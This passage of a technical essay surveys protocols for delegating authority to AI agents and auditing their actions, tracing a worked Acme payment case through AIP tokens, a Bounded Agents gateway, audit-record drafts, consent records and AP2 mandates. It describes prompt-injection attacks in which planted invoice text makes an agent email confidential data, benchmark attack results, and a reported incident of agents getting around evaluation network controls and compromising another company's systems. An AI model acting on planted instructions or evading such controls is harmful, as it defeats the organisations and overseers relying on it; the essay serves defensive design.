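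The token doesn't enforce Alice's limit on *total* spending either. Prakash defines the budget as a ceiling for each token and leaves the surrounding software to add up spending across tokens. The finance agent could give three subagents €4,000 each, and all three tokens would be valid. The only budget check Prakash specifies when a token is used is that the figure isn't negative, so the bank would have to compare the payment with the ceiling itself.

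The purpose field is also easy to satisfy, since the single word "payment" would pass. The field still helps an investigator when agents fill it in honestly, and other parties can compare the stated purpose with what happened.

After the payment, the subagent may append a *completion block* with a hash of the result, the status and the cost. By default, the block is the subagent's own account of its work. The finance agent or an outside auditor can check the result and add a signature, but AIP doesn't require them to.

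Prakash states that each agent signs its block with its own key. But in the paper's worked example, the service that receives the token fetches only the root's public key. With that key, the service can follow Biscuit's throwaway keys through the chain, but it can't connect Block 1 with the finance agent's published key, so any holder of the token could have written the `delegator` name. A bank that wants proof of the finance agent's involvement should require the kind of outside signature that Biscuit supports and check it against that agent's published key.

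### What the tests measured

Prakash wrote the protocol in Python and Rust and timed both versions on one laptop. Verifying a single-hop token took an average of 0.189 milliseconds in Python and 0.049 in Rust over 1,000 runs. The token was 356 bytes. Prakash also tested chains, running 100 trials at each depth. A token with five delegation blocks took under 0.75 milliseconds to verify in either language and was smaller than 2.5 kilobytes. Each block added about 340 to 380 bytes, noticeably less than a record in Liu and colleagues' draft.

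In two trials with real requests, signed chains added too little delay to justify rejecting them. Over a local web connection, a chained token added 0.18 milliseconds to a tool call that took 0.30 without authentication. When one agent passed a task to another, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds on average. That trial had only ten runs, but the protocol's share was so small that more runs would hardly matter.

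For security, Prakash made 100 attempts at each of six attacks against AIP and two simpler setups. A setup with no signatures stopped none of them. The other results were as follows:

| Attack | Stopped by AIP | Stopped by a plain signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the delegated scope | 100% | 100% |
| Delegating again when the maximum depth is one | 100% | 0% |
| Presenting a token that expired a minute ago | 100% | 100% |
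| Presenting a token signed with an unrelated key | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving the purpose field empty | 100% | 0% |
| Changing a character in the token | 100% | 100% |

In a separate test, both implementations rejected all 100 attempts to widen authority by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry.

These results show that the code follows its own rules, but they are weak evidence that it is secure in use. Repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little to the first result. The plain JWT failed only where it had no rule to apply, because it has no depth limit and does not require a purpose. Prakash leaves a comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system to future work. That comparison matters because Prakash describes OAuth's token exchange as keeping no record of the original chain, although RFC 8693 allows nested actors. None of the six attacks involved a stolen key or someone replaying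 a token before it expired.

### Who holds the keys

A stolen key is the more serious worry, because signed chains give every delegating agent a private key to protect. These agents read text from strangers and often run on ordinary computers. Someone who copies the finance agent's key and current token can sign new transfers that pass every check. Prakash accepts that AIP has no defense once an attacker has an agent's private key.

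Attenuation reduces the damage from such a theft because the thief cannot raise the limit in Alice's block or extend her deadline. Someone who stole Alice's own key could do both, so keys near the start of the chain need the most protection, and keys that expire after a few minutes are enough for agents near the end.

Separate signatures also offer less protection if one party controls several of the keys. In AIP, an agent that starts a short-lived subagent generates the subagent's keys itself, so the finance agent could have signed the completion block that supposedly came from its subagent. Alice's block comes from "the human's system," which might be a server at Acme. If Acme keeps all these keys on one machine, an intruder there can forge the entire chain, just as they could if a single authorization server signed it.

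Whether a single server can forge the chain depends on how a company stores its keys, and the token doesn't reveal that. Even in the worst case, the bank has a record signed with Acme's keys, and Acme would have to explain how the signatures got there. The advantage over a single server is largest when the delegators belong to different companies, because none of them has the others' keys.

### Companies with no prior agreement

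A central server is least practical for transfers of authority between companies. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes the problem for WIMSE, the IETF working group on identifying software that runs across several systems. The draft lists requirements but does not propose a token format. In its central case, a service in one company receives a request from another company's agent, and the two companies have no earlier agreement about that interaction.

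Reece wants the service to decide without calling the agent's home company. The call adds delay and makes every payment depend on another company's server. It also reveals to that company where and when its agent is acting. The service should work from the chain and its own stored keys and revocation data, and refuse the request if the revocation data is too old. A signed chain suits this approach quite well. The service must also be able to verify that authority narrowed at every hop and that no intermediary changed the principal's name.

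Reece divides the problem of trusting an unfamiliar company into two parts. Getting a public key for "Acme" is a technical problem that public infrastructure can handle. Knowing that the key belongs to the real Acme requires some initial act of trust, and no technique removes that need. After that first contact, Acme can sign each new key with the old one, so the bank doesn't have to establish trust again whenever the key changes.

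In AIP, each web-based agent publishes a document containing its public key and signs it with the matching private key. Prakash argues that a forged document would fail the signature check unless the forger had that private key. This is true if the bank already knows the genuine public key, but on first contact it doesn't. An attacker who controls Acme's website could then publish a document with a new public key and sign it with the new private key.

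Under the requirements, the bank should also look beyond the chain and check both whether the agent may make payments and whether Alice is entitled to pay from this particular account. If it checks only the first, someone might trick the agent into paying from another person's account. If the agent inherits all of Alice's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gets them too.

Reece also wants the delegated authority itself to state which actions need a person's approval, so that no subagent can drop the requirement. Neither of the two outside projects that reported their progress has managed this. The EMILIA project reports that its current mapping to the OAuth and WIMSE formats has no place for the requirement, and OASNT keeps it in the receiving service's policy. In a July draft, *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation*, Rampalli (2026) treats the chain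 of hops and the named human at its root as separate layers of evidence and compares both with an earlier list of nine requirements.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the money. If the subagent runs on a computer where Alice is logged in to the bank, it can pay through her session without ever presenting the chain, and the chain would still verify. Reece states that verification then shows only what the agent presented, not that the delegation governed the action.

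The draft is an individual submission. Reece posted the current version, revision 02, on 31 August 2026. Reece claims to have an implementation that covers all ten current requirements but has not given details. In July, Reece filed a patent disclosure with the IETF that refers to the requirements section of revision 01. Anyone planning to build on the draft should read that disclosure.

### Permitted steps that add up to a prohibited result

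Even a perfect chain permits some sequences of actions that nobody intended. Suppose Alice also lets the finance agent send email so it can answer suppliers' questions. The agent is now allowed to read confidential invoices and write to outsiders, so an attacker who plants instructions in an invoice can get it to email those invoices to an outsider. Every signature would be valid, and each step would be within the agent's scope.

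Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a preprint from August, argues that recording a delegation chain is not the same as limiting it, and that checking each action separately cannot catch such combinations. Muruaga's alternative describes authority as four sets: the permitted resources R, action types A and data classes D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. When authority passes from party 1 to party 2, the result is

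```
(R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

The recipient keeps only the resources, actions and data that both sides allow, and it inherits every prohibition from either side. A gateway between the agents and their tools records what has happened in the session. If the prohibitions rule out combining "read confidential data" with "send outside," then once any agent in the chain has read confidential data, the gateway refuses every agent's requests to send outside.

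Muruaga tested this assuming the attacker already controls the model. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. The gateway stopped every attempt to send out data or money, whereas 75% to 100% of attempts succeeded without it, depending on the domain. In another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

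That last figure shows how much the approach depends on someone listing every dangerous combination in advance. Muruaga's proof that prohibited outcomes cannot occur assumes that this list is complete and that the gateway considers actions one at a time. The approach doesn't prevent harm from a single action that the agent is allowed to take: 60.4% of InjecAgent's "direct harm" attacks still worked. It also blocks some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the rate at which agents completed the user's task fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the steps that needed approval, and by 13.9 when the system refused those steps.

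For Acme, the main drawback is that the gateway has to monitor every action as it happens, which brings back the kind of central, always-available service that an offline chain was meant to avoid. The two can work together, with Acme's gateway checking for forbidden combinations of actions and the bank verifying the chain that arrives with each payment. The bank cannot detect those combinations from the chain alone, because the chain doesn't show that the subagent read a confidential file ten minutes earlier. The gateway's memory also ends with the session, and in Muruaga's tests an attacker got through by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next.

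## Keeping separate audit records joined by a shared identifier

The subagent's token was issued at 10:05, so it cannot contain Ben's approval at 10:12 or Alice's revocation at 10:20. Signed chains have the same problem. A holder can add a block to a Biscuit token after it leaves the issuer, but a subagent that has just lost its authority has no reason to add a block recording the revocation.

A credential fixes what its holder may do at one moment, but an agent's authority may change several times before it finishes a task. Very short token lifetimes reduce this mismatch but make tokens worse as records. If the subagent renewed its token every minute, someone would have to keep sixty tokens for an hour's work. Even a complete set would show only what the agent was permitted to do, not whether it used those permissions or what a person had told it to do.

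An agent's own log could fill those gaps, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between companies. Acme runs the subagent, so the bank has no particular reason to accept an entry in the subagent's log showing that the bank received notice of the revocation at 10:21. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that an agent recording itself can produce useful data but not evidence that binds a third party. They propose that people, agents and services each record their own part of a task, using shared identifiers so that an auditor can join the records afterwards.

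In one of their examples, a traveler asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveler ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. To get a refund, the traveler needs to know which of the three agents was at fault, and that probably requires records from all three.

### Who writes each record

In this architecture, Alice is the *user*, who must state what she wants in a form that others can verify later, such as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. The two agents must stay within the authority they received and pass along the principal's identity unchanged. The bank is a *service*. It enforces the subagent's authorization and records each request as it arrived, regardless of what the subagent reports. An *auditing service* converts records to a common form and signs them, and an *audit store*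 keeps them. An *auditor* then compares the records with Alice's intent and the authority in force at the time.

The auditing service should be independent of the people and programs it records. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow two exceptions. The process that hosts an agent may also record it, and agents may keep their own stores and send records to one another. They acknowledge that both require more trust in whoever runs the agent. If Acme chose either, an investigator would have to rely much more on the bank's records.

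These records are for investigating an agent's actions after the fact. Using them to stop an agent mid-task is out of scope, so nothing described here would have blocked the 10:22 payment.

The draft, whose revision 01 dates from 7 September 2026, defines four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | Alice's instruction at 10:00; Ben's approval at 10:12 |
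| Action | What an agent did to another system, at the point where it took effect | The payments at 10:13 and 10:22 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints | The transfer to the subagent at 10:05 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what is permitted, such as a grant, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | Alice's grant at 10:00; her revocation at 10:20 |

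The transfer at 10:05 also needs a transition record, because it changed what the subagent could do. Ben's approval doesn't need one, because it added no authority. If Alice had required a manager's approval for anything above €2,500, his decision would have been a *step-up approval*, which adds authority, and it would have needed both kinds of record. (What the interaction record should contain about his decision is a separate problem.)

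The draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In one passage, the agent writes it, while services write "service records," which aren't among the four types. In another, the record comes from the boundary where the action took effect, which would be the bank. The bank's record is much better evidence of what the subagent requested. Ideally, the agent and the bank would each write one so that an auditor could compare them.

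### The trace and parent identifiers

Two identifiers join the records. The trace identifier is the same for every record in a *run*, meaning everything that follows from one request by a user. The parent identifier points to the event that led directly to this one. Here is Alice's morning as a set of such records, all with the trace identifier `acme-1001`:

```
record    time   event                            written by  parent
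int-001   10:00  Alice instructs finance agent    Acme        none
auth-001  10:00  Finance agent gains authority    Acme        int-001
del-001   10:05  Finance agent delegates          Acme        int-001
auth-002  10:05  Subagent gains authority         Acme        del-001
int-002   10:12  Ben approves EUR2600             Acme        del-001
act-001   10:13  Payment of EUR2600               bank        int-002
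int-003   10:20  Alice tells agent to stop paying Acme        int-001
auth-003  10:20  Finance agent loses authority    Acme        int-003
act-002   10:22  Payment of EUR1000               bank        del-001
```

An auditor can trace the first payment through its parent records to Ben's approval, then to the delegation, and finally to Alice's instruction. The second payment also traces back to Alice, but the chain contains no approval from Ben, so nobody approved that payment as a separate step. The auditor could not see this difference from the bank's log alone.

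However, the revocation isn't on either path, because parent links record causes and the revocation didn't cause the second payment. To find it, an auditor has to collect every record with the same trace identifier, not just follow the parent links. The draft's samples also allow only one parent for each record, so if two managers had to approve a payment, one of their approvals would be off the path.

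The identifiers can go in the headers of web requests or in a new `audit` claim in the access token. The token's signature prevents an agent from changing the trace identifier. But the parent identifier changes from one action to the next, so putting it in the token would require a new token for each payment. A header is easier to update, but also easier for a faulty agent to get wrong. W3C Trace Context, a convention that monitoring tools use to follow requests between systems, could be the basis, but Kühlewind and Birkholz would have to add identity, delegation and authorization state to it. No central component matches the records, so the method works only if the bank copies the identifiers it receives. The method also reduces privacy, because services that see the same identifier can link Alice's activities.

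Inside the bank, transaction tokens could carry the same context from the payment interface to the ledger. One revision of the transaction tokens draft expired in September, but Kühlewind and Birkholz cite a later one, revision 11, dated 30 July 2026.

Their sample token needs correcting before anyone copies it. According to their text, a human user is the `sub` of every token issued for the run. The sample puts the agent there instead:

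```json
"sub": "agent-42",
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42"]
}
```

In the sample, the user appears only in the list inside the new `audit` claim. The sample also has no `act` claim, although the text keeps the cryptographic delegation chain there. A bank that had not yet implemented the `audit` claim would log the agent as the principal and have no record of the user, just as it would with a service account. Implementers should follow the text, which agrees with RFC 8693. The authors describe the field names and encodings as placeholders. They also leave for future work a way to reconcile the two chains, which they will need if a token's `act` and `audit` claims ever disagree.

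### Permission requested, granted, effective and used

A log entry that includes "permission: payments" could mean several things. Suppose that the finance agent had asked Alice for authority to spend €10,000, and she had agreed to €5,000:

| Permission | Meaning | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | What the agent asked for | Payments up to €10,000 |
| Granted | What the principal agreed to | Payments up to €5,000 in total until 11:00 |
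| Effective | The authority in force when the agent acted | Up to €5,000 at 10:13; none at 10:22 |
| Used | What the agent did | €2,600, then €1,000 |

The trade-press article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Infosecurity Magazine) distinguishes access granted at deployment from the permissions in force when an action occurs. It recommends that the authorization record also include the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval the action required.

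In the sample action record, the `authorization` field has the same scope and expiry time as the sample token. If the bank filled it in that way at 10:22, the field would contain "payments" and "11:00". That would accurately describe the token's permission, but a reader could easily mistake it for the effective permission, which can't be determined without the transition records.

(Engineers sometimes use "effective permission" for whatever a system would let someone do. In that sense the subagent still had permission at 10:22, because the bank accepted its token. Here the term means the authority that Alice had left in force.)

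Failed requests are easy to miss because they change no permissions and so produce no transition record. If the authorization server refuses the €10,000, its own record of the request has to show the refusal. That record is worth keeping because an agent that repeatedly requests more than it needs may be misconfigured or under an attacker's control.

An action record should also identify the token that the bank accepted. Kühlewind and Birkholz list this link as future work, and their sample has no field for it. The record should contain an identifier for the token, not the token itself, because anyone who finds a live bearer token in a log can use it. Logs tend to get copied into backups, support tickets and auditors' files, and entries in an append-only log can't be deleted.

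A JWT can carry a unique identifier in a claim called `jti`. The identifier is useless to a thief, but an investigator can use it to ask Acme which exchange produced the token. It also distinguishes the token issued at 10:05 from a renewal at 10:12 that names the same parties. For the shared API key, a label such as `acme-07` in the bank's log line serves the same purpose.

### Replaying Alice's morning

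Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time. Each transition record contains the old and new states, the event that triggered the change and the person or program responsible. An auditor finds the authority in force at a given moment by sorting the records by time and applying each change up to that moment.

The record of Alice's revocation could look like this:

```json
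{
  "event_id": "auth-003",
  "trace_id": "acme-1001",
  "parent_id": "int-003",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T10:20:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "holder": "acme-finance-agent",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["invoices:read", "payments"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["invoices:read"] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_revocation" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "alice@acme" }
}
```

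The `holder` field is an addition to the draft's format. The draft's sample names the user who made the change but not the agent whose permission changed. With two agents in one run, an auditor needs both. Sorted by time, the three transitions are:

```
10:00  finance agent  {}                        -> {invoices:read, payments}
10:05  subagent       {}                        -> {payments}
10:20  finance agent  {invoices:read, payments} -> {invoices:read}
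```

Applied literally, these records give the wrong answer for the subagent. Nothing changes its state after 10:05, so it would still have authority to pay at 10:22. The auditor needs a rule for how a revocation affects agents further down the chain, and the draft doesn't provide one. The Coalition for Secure AI's recommendation, that revoking a delegation should invalidate everything downstream, supplies a sensible rule. Under it, the subagent has only the authority that it received *and* that the finance agent still holds:

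```
10:13  {payments} ∩ {invoices:read, payments} = {payments}
10:22  {payments} ∩ {invoices:read}           = {}
```

The auditor uses the delegation record to find whose authority to intersect. Acme could instead write a separate transition record for every subagent that loses authority, but it would need to know about all of them at 10:20.

The spending limit requires the action records too. Before the first payment, nobody had spent any of the €5,000. Before the second, €5,000 − €2,600 = €2,400 remained. The two payments therefore compare as follows:

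| Check | €2,600 at 10:13 | €1,000 at 10:22 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the remaining limit? | Yes, €5,000 remained | Yes, €2,400 remained |
| Before the token expired at 11:00? | Yes | Yes |
| Before Alice revoked the authority? | Yes | No, two minutes after |
| Authorized? | Yes | No |

The authorization server set the expiry time before the subagent had done anything, and Alice's revocation came later. If a log keeps only the expiry time, the second payment will look legitimate.

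An unauthorized payment doesn't mean the bank did anything wrong. At 10:22 it may have had no way of knowing about the revocation, and a replay of its own records would still show authority until 11:00. To assign responsibility, an investigator also needs to know when Acme sent notice and when the bank received it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest reusing OAuth's draft on status lists, through which an issuer publishes whether its tokens are still valid. If the bank recorded its last check of such a list, it could show what information it had when it paid.

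The result also depends on two clocks. No parent link connects the revocation to the payment, so their order can be determined only by comparing Acme's timestamp with the bank's. If Acme's clock were three minutes slow, Alice would actually have revoked the authority at 10:23, and the payment would have been authorized.

The draft's four samples share a trace identifier, and they show how a replay can expose a problem. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, at 10:02, a user approves expanding the scope from reading the calendar to writing to it. The samples were probably meant to illustrate each format separately, but an auditor who read them as a single run would have to ask why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before anyone allowed it.

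### What attestation and a transparency log add

A replay is only as reliable as the records it uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional protections, which a deployment can use separately or together.

*Attestation* supports the claim that a record is authentic. In its simplest form, the agent or service signs its own record. A stronger form, remote attestation, also produces evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. A separate verifier checks that evidence and issues a result, which the record can include. The bank could use the result to check that Acme's recorder was running the expected software. But that software would still sign a false entry if someone gave it false information.

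A *transparency log* is an append-only register. When someone submits a signed record, the log issues a receipt that proves the record existed in that form when it was registered. Nobody can later change the record or show different auditors different histories without detection.

This would be very useful for dating the revocation. Suppose Acme notices the second payment the next day and wants its money back. It now has a motive to write a revocation record and backdate it to 10:20. Acme can sign that record with a genuine key, and attestation might not help if its recorder accepts whatever time an operator enters. But if Acme normally registers its records within seconds, a revocation that reached the log a day late would stand out. If both companies used the same log, a revocation's position ahead of the payment would also help resolve a disagreement between their clocks.

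A receipt establishes when a record reached the log, but not when the event happened. An honest record may arrive late, and the draft lets participants register records "as soon as network conditions permit." A receipt also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a record that nobody submits leaves no gap. Where a compromised log is a serious worry, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

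### Where records go missing

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems the architecture cannot solve. One is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the bank recorded nothing at 10:22, Acme would have only its own agent's account of the request. Another is collusion among the operators of all the roles, because every check in the design compares one party's record with another's. The last is the alignment of the model behind the agent. The records may show that an agent exceeded its authority, but keeping them doesn't make the agent less likely to do so.

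A service can also leave a gap without being hostile. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who is building a competing way to delegate credentials, describes a shopper whose agent works across many retail sites. Some sites have no OAuth server and accept only a session cookie, so those retailers never see the delegation. Sweeney asked for evidence that attaches to the action regardless of how the agent logged in, and for guidance on delegation chains in which some hops use cookies or API keys.

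Kühlewind (2026) replied that composing delegation chains was out of scope, but that the architecture should also work with authorization systems other than OAuth. It can in principle, because a trace identifier in a header doesn't depend on the type of login. But the retailer would still need to log the header, and it has little reason to if it sees only an ordinary customer session. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the question, but the objection seems right, particularly for consumer agents.

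A shared identifier is less reliable when an agent leaves its permitted route. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around controls on internet access during an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July. A shared identifier could have shortened the four-day gap only if the agents had attached it to the requests they used in the attack. Auditors can't count on that, so they will still need to match records by time, network address and content for the incidents that matter most.

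### One recorder instead of many

Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, takes nearly the opposite approach, placing a single *governing enforcement component* between the agent and anything it tries to change. This component enforces policy, writes every event to one append-only log, and signs a summary when the session closes. It must store that summary before confirming the closure to anyone outside. No agent or person may suppress or alter the records.

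This makes replay simpler, because one component puts all the events in order. The component can also intervene, which Kühlewind and Birkholz's records cannot do. If an agent's action doesn't match what it declared in advance, the component must raise an alert and pause the session until the escalation process resolves the problem. The summary identifies the governing credential by its `jti`, as recommended above, but this is the credential in force when the session opened, so an investigator looking into a change at 10:20 needs the full event log.

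All the evidence comes from one source, which is the design's weakness. Sato defines three levels of protection for the component. At the lowest, it is a library inside the application and signs with a key the application manages, so whoever controls the application could forge the log, despite the rule against it. Only the highest level requires hardware-backed attestation and registration in a transparency log. Even then, the record doesn't include the bank's independent account of the payment. This may be acceptable for Acme's internal systems, but it is poorly suited to a dispute with another company. Sato posted revision 01 on 24 May 2026 with an expiry date of 24 November, so it is worth checking for a newer revision.

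### The proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is an individual submission that they want a working group to develop. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request to the IETF for a Birds of a Feather session, a meeting to judge whether a topic has enough support and a clear enough scope to justify a working group. Its history begins on 22 May 2026 and shows that the IETF declined the request on 6 July, but includes no reason.

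In a message to the remote attestation group, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (2026) reported that Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap between the proposal and four existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE. Fossati thought this was both good and bad, and suggested telling those groups about the proposal early. The proposed charter excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks, and the request for a session lists only one entirely new component, a data model for the records.

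Fossati's concern applies most strongly to the proposed format for delegation chains, because the OAuth group already has more such proposals than it can easily compare. The transition records are more distinctive, because neither an `act` claim nor a signed chain has a place to record a later revocation.

The session took place in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists it among several discussions there about identifying agents. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of solution drafts and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. This kind of session cannot create a working group by itself, because the IETF's steering group has to approve a charter. Anyone planning to build on the record formats may want to check whether it has done so, though the field names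 are likely to change either way.

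## Recording what a person agreed to

Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture includes a record for Ben's approval, but Acme could fill it in with little more than his name and the time. If the supplier later turned out to be fake, nobody could tell from that record whether Ben had seen the supplier's account number or only a button marked "Approve". Delegation chains have a similar gap at their start, because they can show that Alice's authority reached the subagent but contain very little about what she thought she was authorizing.

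Suppose that the subagent pays the wrong supplier. There are three possible explanations:

- Alice or Ben agreed to the wrong payment.
- An agent departed from what they agreed to, by mistake or because of planted text.
- The bank carried out something other than the request it received.

A different party would probably bear the loss under each explanation. The bank's log and the signed request can confirm or rule out the third. To choose between the first two, an investigator has to compare the payment with what Alice and Ben agreed to, which a chain of software identities doesn't record. Every signature would be valid under either explanation, so stronger keys wouldn't help.

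Recording what a person agreed to matters more for agents than for ordinary software. When Alice presses "pay" in a banking app, fixed code turns the click into one operation, but if she tells an agent to settle the overdue invoices, a language model decides which invoices those are, and the permission she grants is usually broader than the task. A delegation chain that ends at "Alice granted payments" therefore does little to settle a dispute about which payments she agreed to. Acme still needs the chain, because a record of Alice's agreement can't show that a particular payment was made under it.

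### Three things called consent

A log field that reads `consent=true` could refer to any of these:

| | OAuth grant | Consent under the GDPR | Approval of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The person who controls the account or resource | The person whom the data describes | A reviewer, often someone else |
| To what | An application's access, within a scope | Processing of personal data for stated purposes | One proposed operation |
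| How it ends | Expiry or revocation | Withdrawal, which must be as easy as giving consent | Use, expiry or withdrawal |
| Who must be able to prove it | OAuth assigns this to nobody | The organization relying on the consent | Whoever the company's rules name |
| In Acme's case | Alice at 10:00 | Possibly nobody | Ben at 10:12 |

Article 7(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires an organization that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and Acme will usually handle invoices under another, such as a contract or a legal obligation. If an invoice names a supplier's saleswoman, Alice can't consent for her by clicking "Allow" on an OAuth page. If the saleswoman withdraws a consent she gave to Acme, existing tokens keep working unless someone has connected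 the system that records consent to the one that manages tokens.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

### The fields of a consent record

The best-known formats for consent records come from data protection. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published version 1.1 of its *Consent Receipt Specification* in 2018. A receipt is the copy the person keeps. ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification published in August 2023, covers both the receipt and the organization's record. ISO normally reviews such specifications after three years, so implementers should check for a revision.

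| Information | Kantara receipt | ISO/IEC TS 27560 |
|---|---|---|
| Which record this is | `version`, `consentReceiptID` | Schema version and record identifier |
| Who agreed | `piiPrincipalId` | Identifier of the person |
| Who may use the data | `piiControllers`, with contact details | The parties, their roles and contact details |
| What the person agreed to | `services`, `purposes`, `piiCategory`, `thirdPartyDisclosure` | The notice, purposes, legal basis, types of data, recipients and retention period |
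| When and how | `consentTimestamp`, `collectionMethod`, `consentType` | Events, each with a time, type, state and period of validity |
| How it ends | `termination` | Method of withdrawal |

Like the ISO format, Alice's record should identify the notice she saw and treat her consent as something that later events can change. But neither the ISO format nor Kantara's was designed for spending limits or for authority that an agent may pass on. Kantara's `onBehalf` field marks a company that processes data for another company, rather than an agent acting for a person.

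A list that the World Bank presented in November 2026 fits Alice's grant better. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer, a senior digital specialist at the bank, told a webinar that every grant should name three parties: the principal, the grantor (who gives the authority) and the actor (who receives it). It should also set out what the actor may do and within what limits, whether one person can act alone or several must act jointly, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force, and whether the actor may pass it on. With a line added for what Alice saw, her record could be:

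```
record       acme-consent-0417
principal    Acme
grantor      alice@acme
actor        acme-finance-agent
permitted    read invoices; pay suppliers
limits       EUR5000 in total
joint        no, Alice alone
valid        2026-10-01, 10:00 to 11:00
status       active; later changes in auth-003
delegable    yes, payments only
shown        consent page, version 12 (stored copy)
```

The tokens named Alice as the subject, so a reader might take her for the principal in every sense. Separate fields for principal and grantor show that she was spending Acme's money. The record number is the one `root_evidence_ref` pointed to in the delegation chain Liu and colleagues proposed. They leave the reference's format and lookup method to each deployment, so the bank would need Acme's cooperation to read the record.

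### Stating an amount and a payee

The bank also needs Alice's limits in a form its software can check. Stating each amount and payee in a scope would require a new label for every payment.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), a standard since May 2023, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`. It holds a list of objects, and each object's `type` determines which other fields it may contain. Adapted from the standard's payment example, a request for the €2,600 could look like this:

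```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "2600.00" },
  "creditorName": "Norwood Supplies",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "..." },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2291"
}]
```

The application sends this to the authorization server, which asks the person to agree to the payment. The server's response lists the details it granted. These can differ from the request, for example because the person chose which account to pay from, so Acme should keep both the request and the granted details. If the token includes the granted details, the bank can refuse a payment of €2,700 or one to a different account.

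Under the standard, each service defines the types it uses. Alice's limit of €5,000 *in total* would need a type with a field for cumulative spending. There is also no general rule for deciding whether one set of details is narrower than another, so Acme's authorization server would need its own code for each type to check a subagent's request against Alice's grant.

The structured data is also not a copy of the page that Alice saw. A badly designed page could leave out the account number even though the request contained it.

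### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, preserves more of what the buyer approved. The current version, specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, was released in April 2026. That month the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced it would develop payment standards from AP2 and a related Mastercard design, so a successor may appear under FIDO's name.

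AP2 authorizes an agent through signed statements called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money what the agent may pay. Either can be *closed*, covering one finished purchase, or *open*, setting conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase with the buyer present:

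1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates. Each contains the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
4. A *Trusted Surface*, a screen that no language model may control, displays the contents. The buyer authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and agrees.
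5. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
6. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, each tied by a hash to the mandate it answers.

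If the merchant raises the price after step 4, the hash no longer matches. In a dispute, the two mandates and two receipts together are good evidence of the items, the price and the buyer's approval.

The buyer may also want to be absent. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The steps are then:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the buyer's conditions.
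2. The Trusted Surface displays the conditions, authenticates the buyer and signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.
3. The buyer leaves.
4. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs the checkout.
5. The agent drafts closed mandates, signs them with its own key and links them to the open ones.
6. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed versions of their respective mandates, and check the signatures and every relevant condition.

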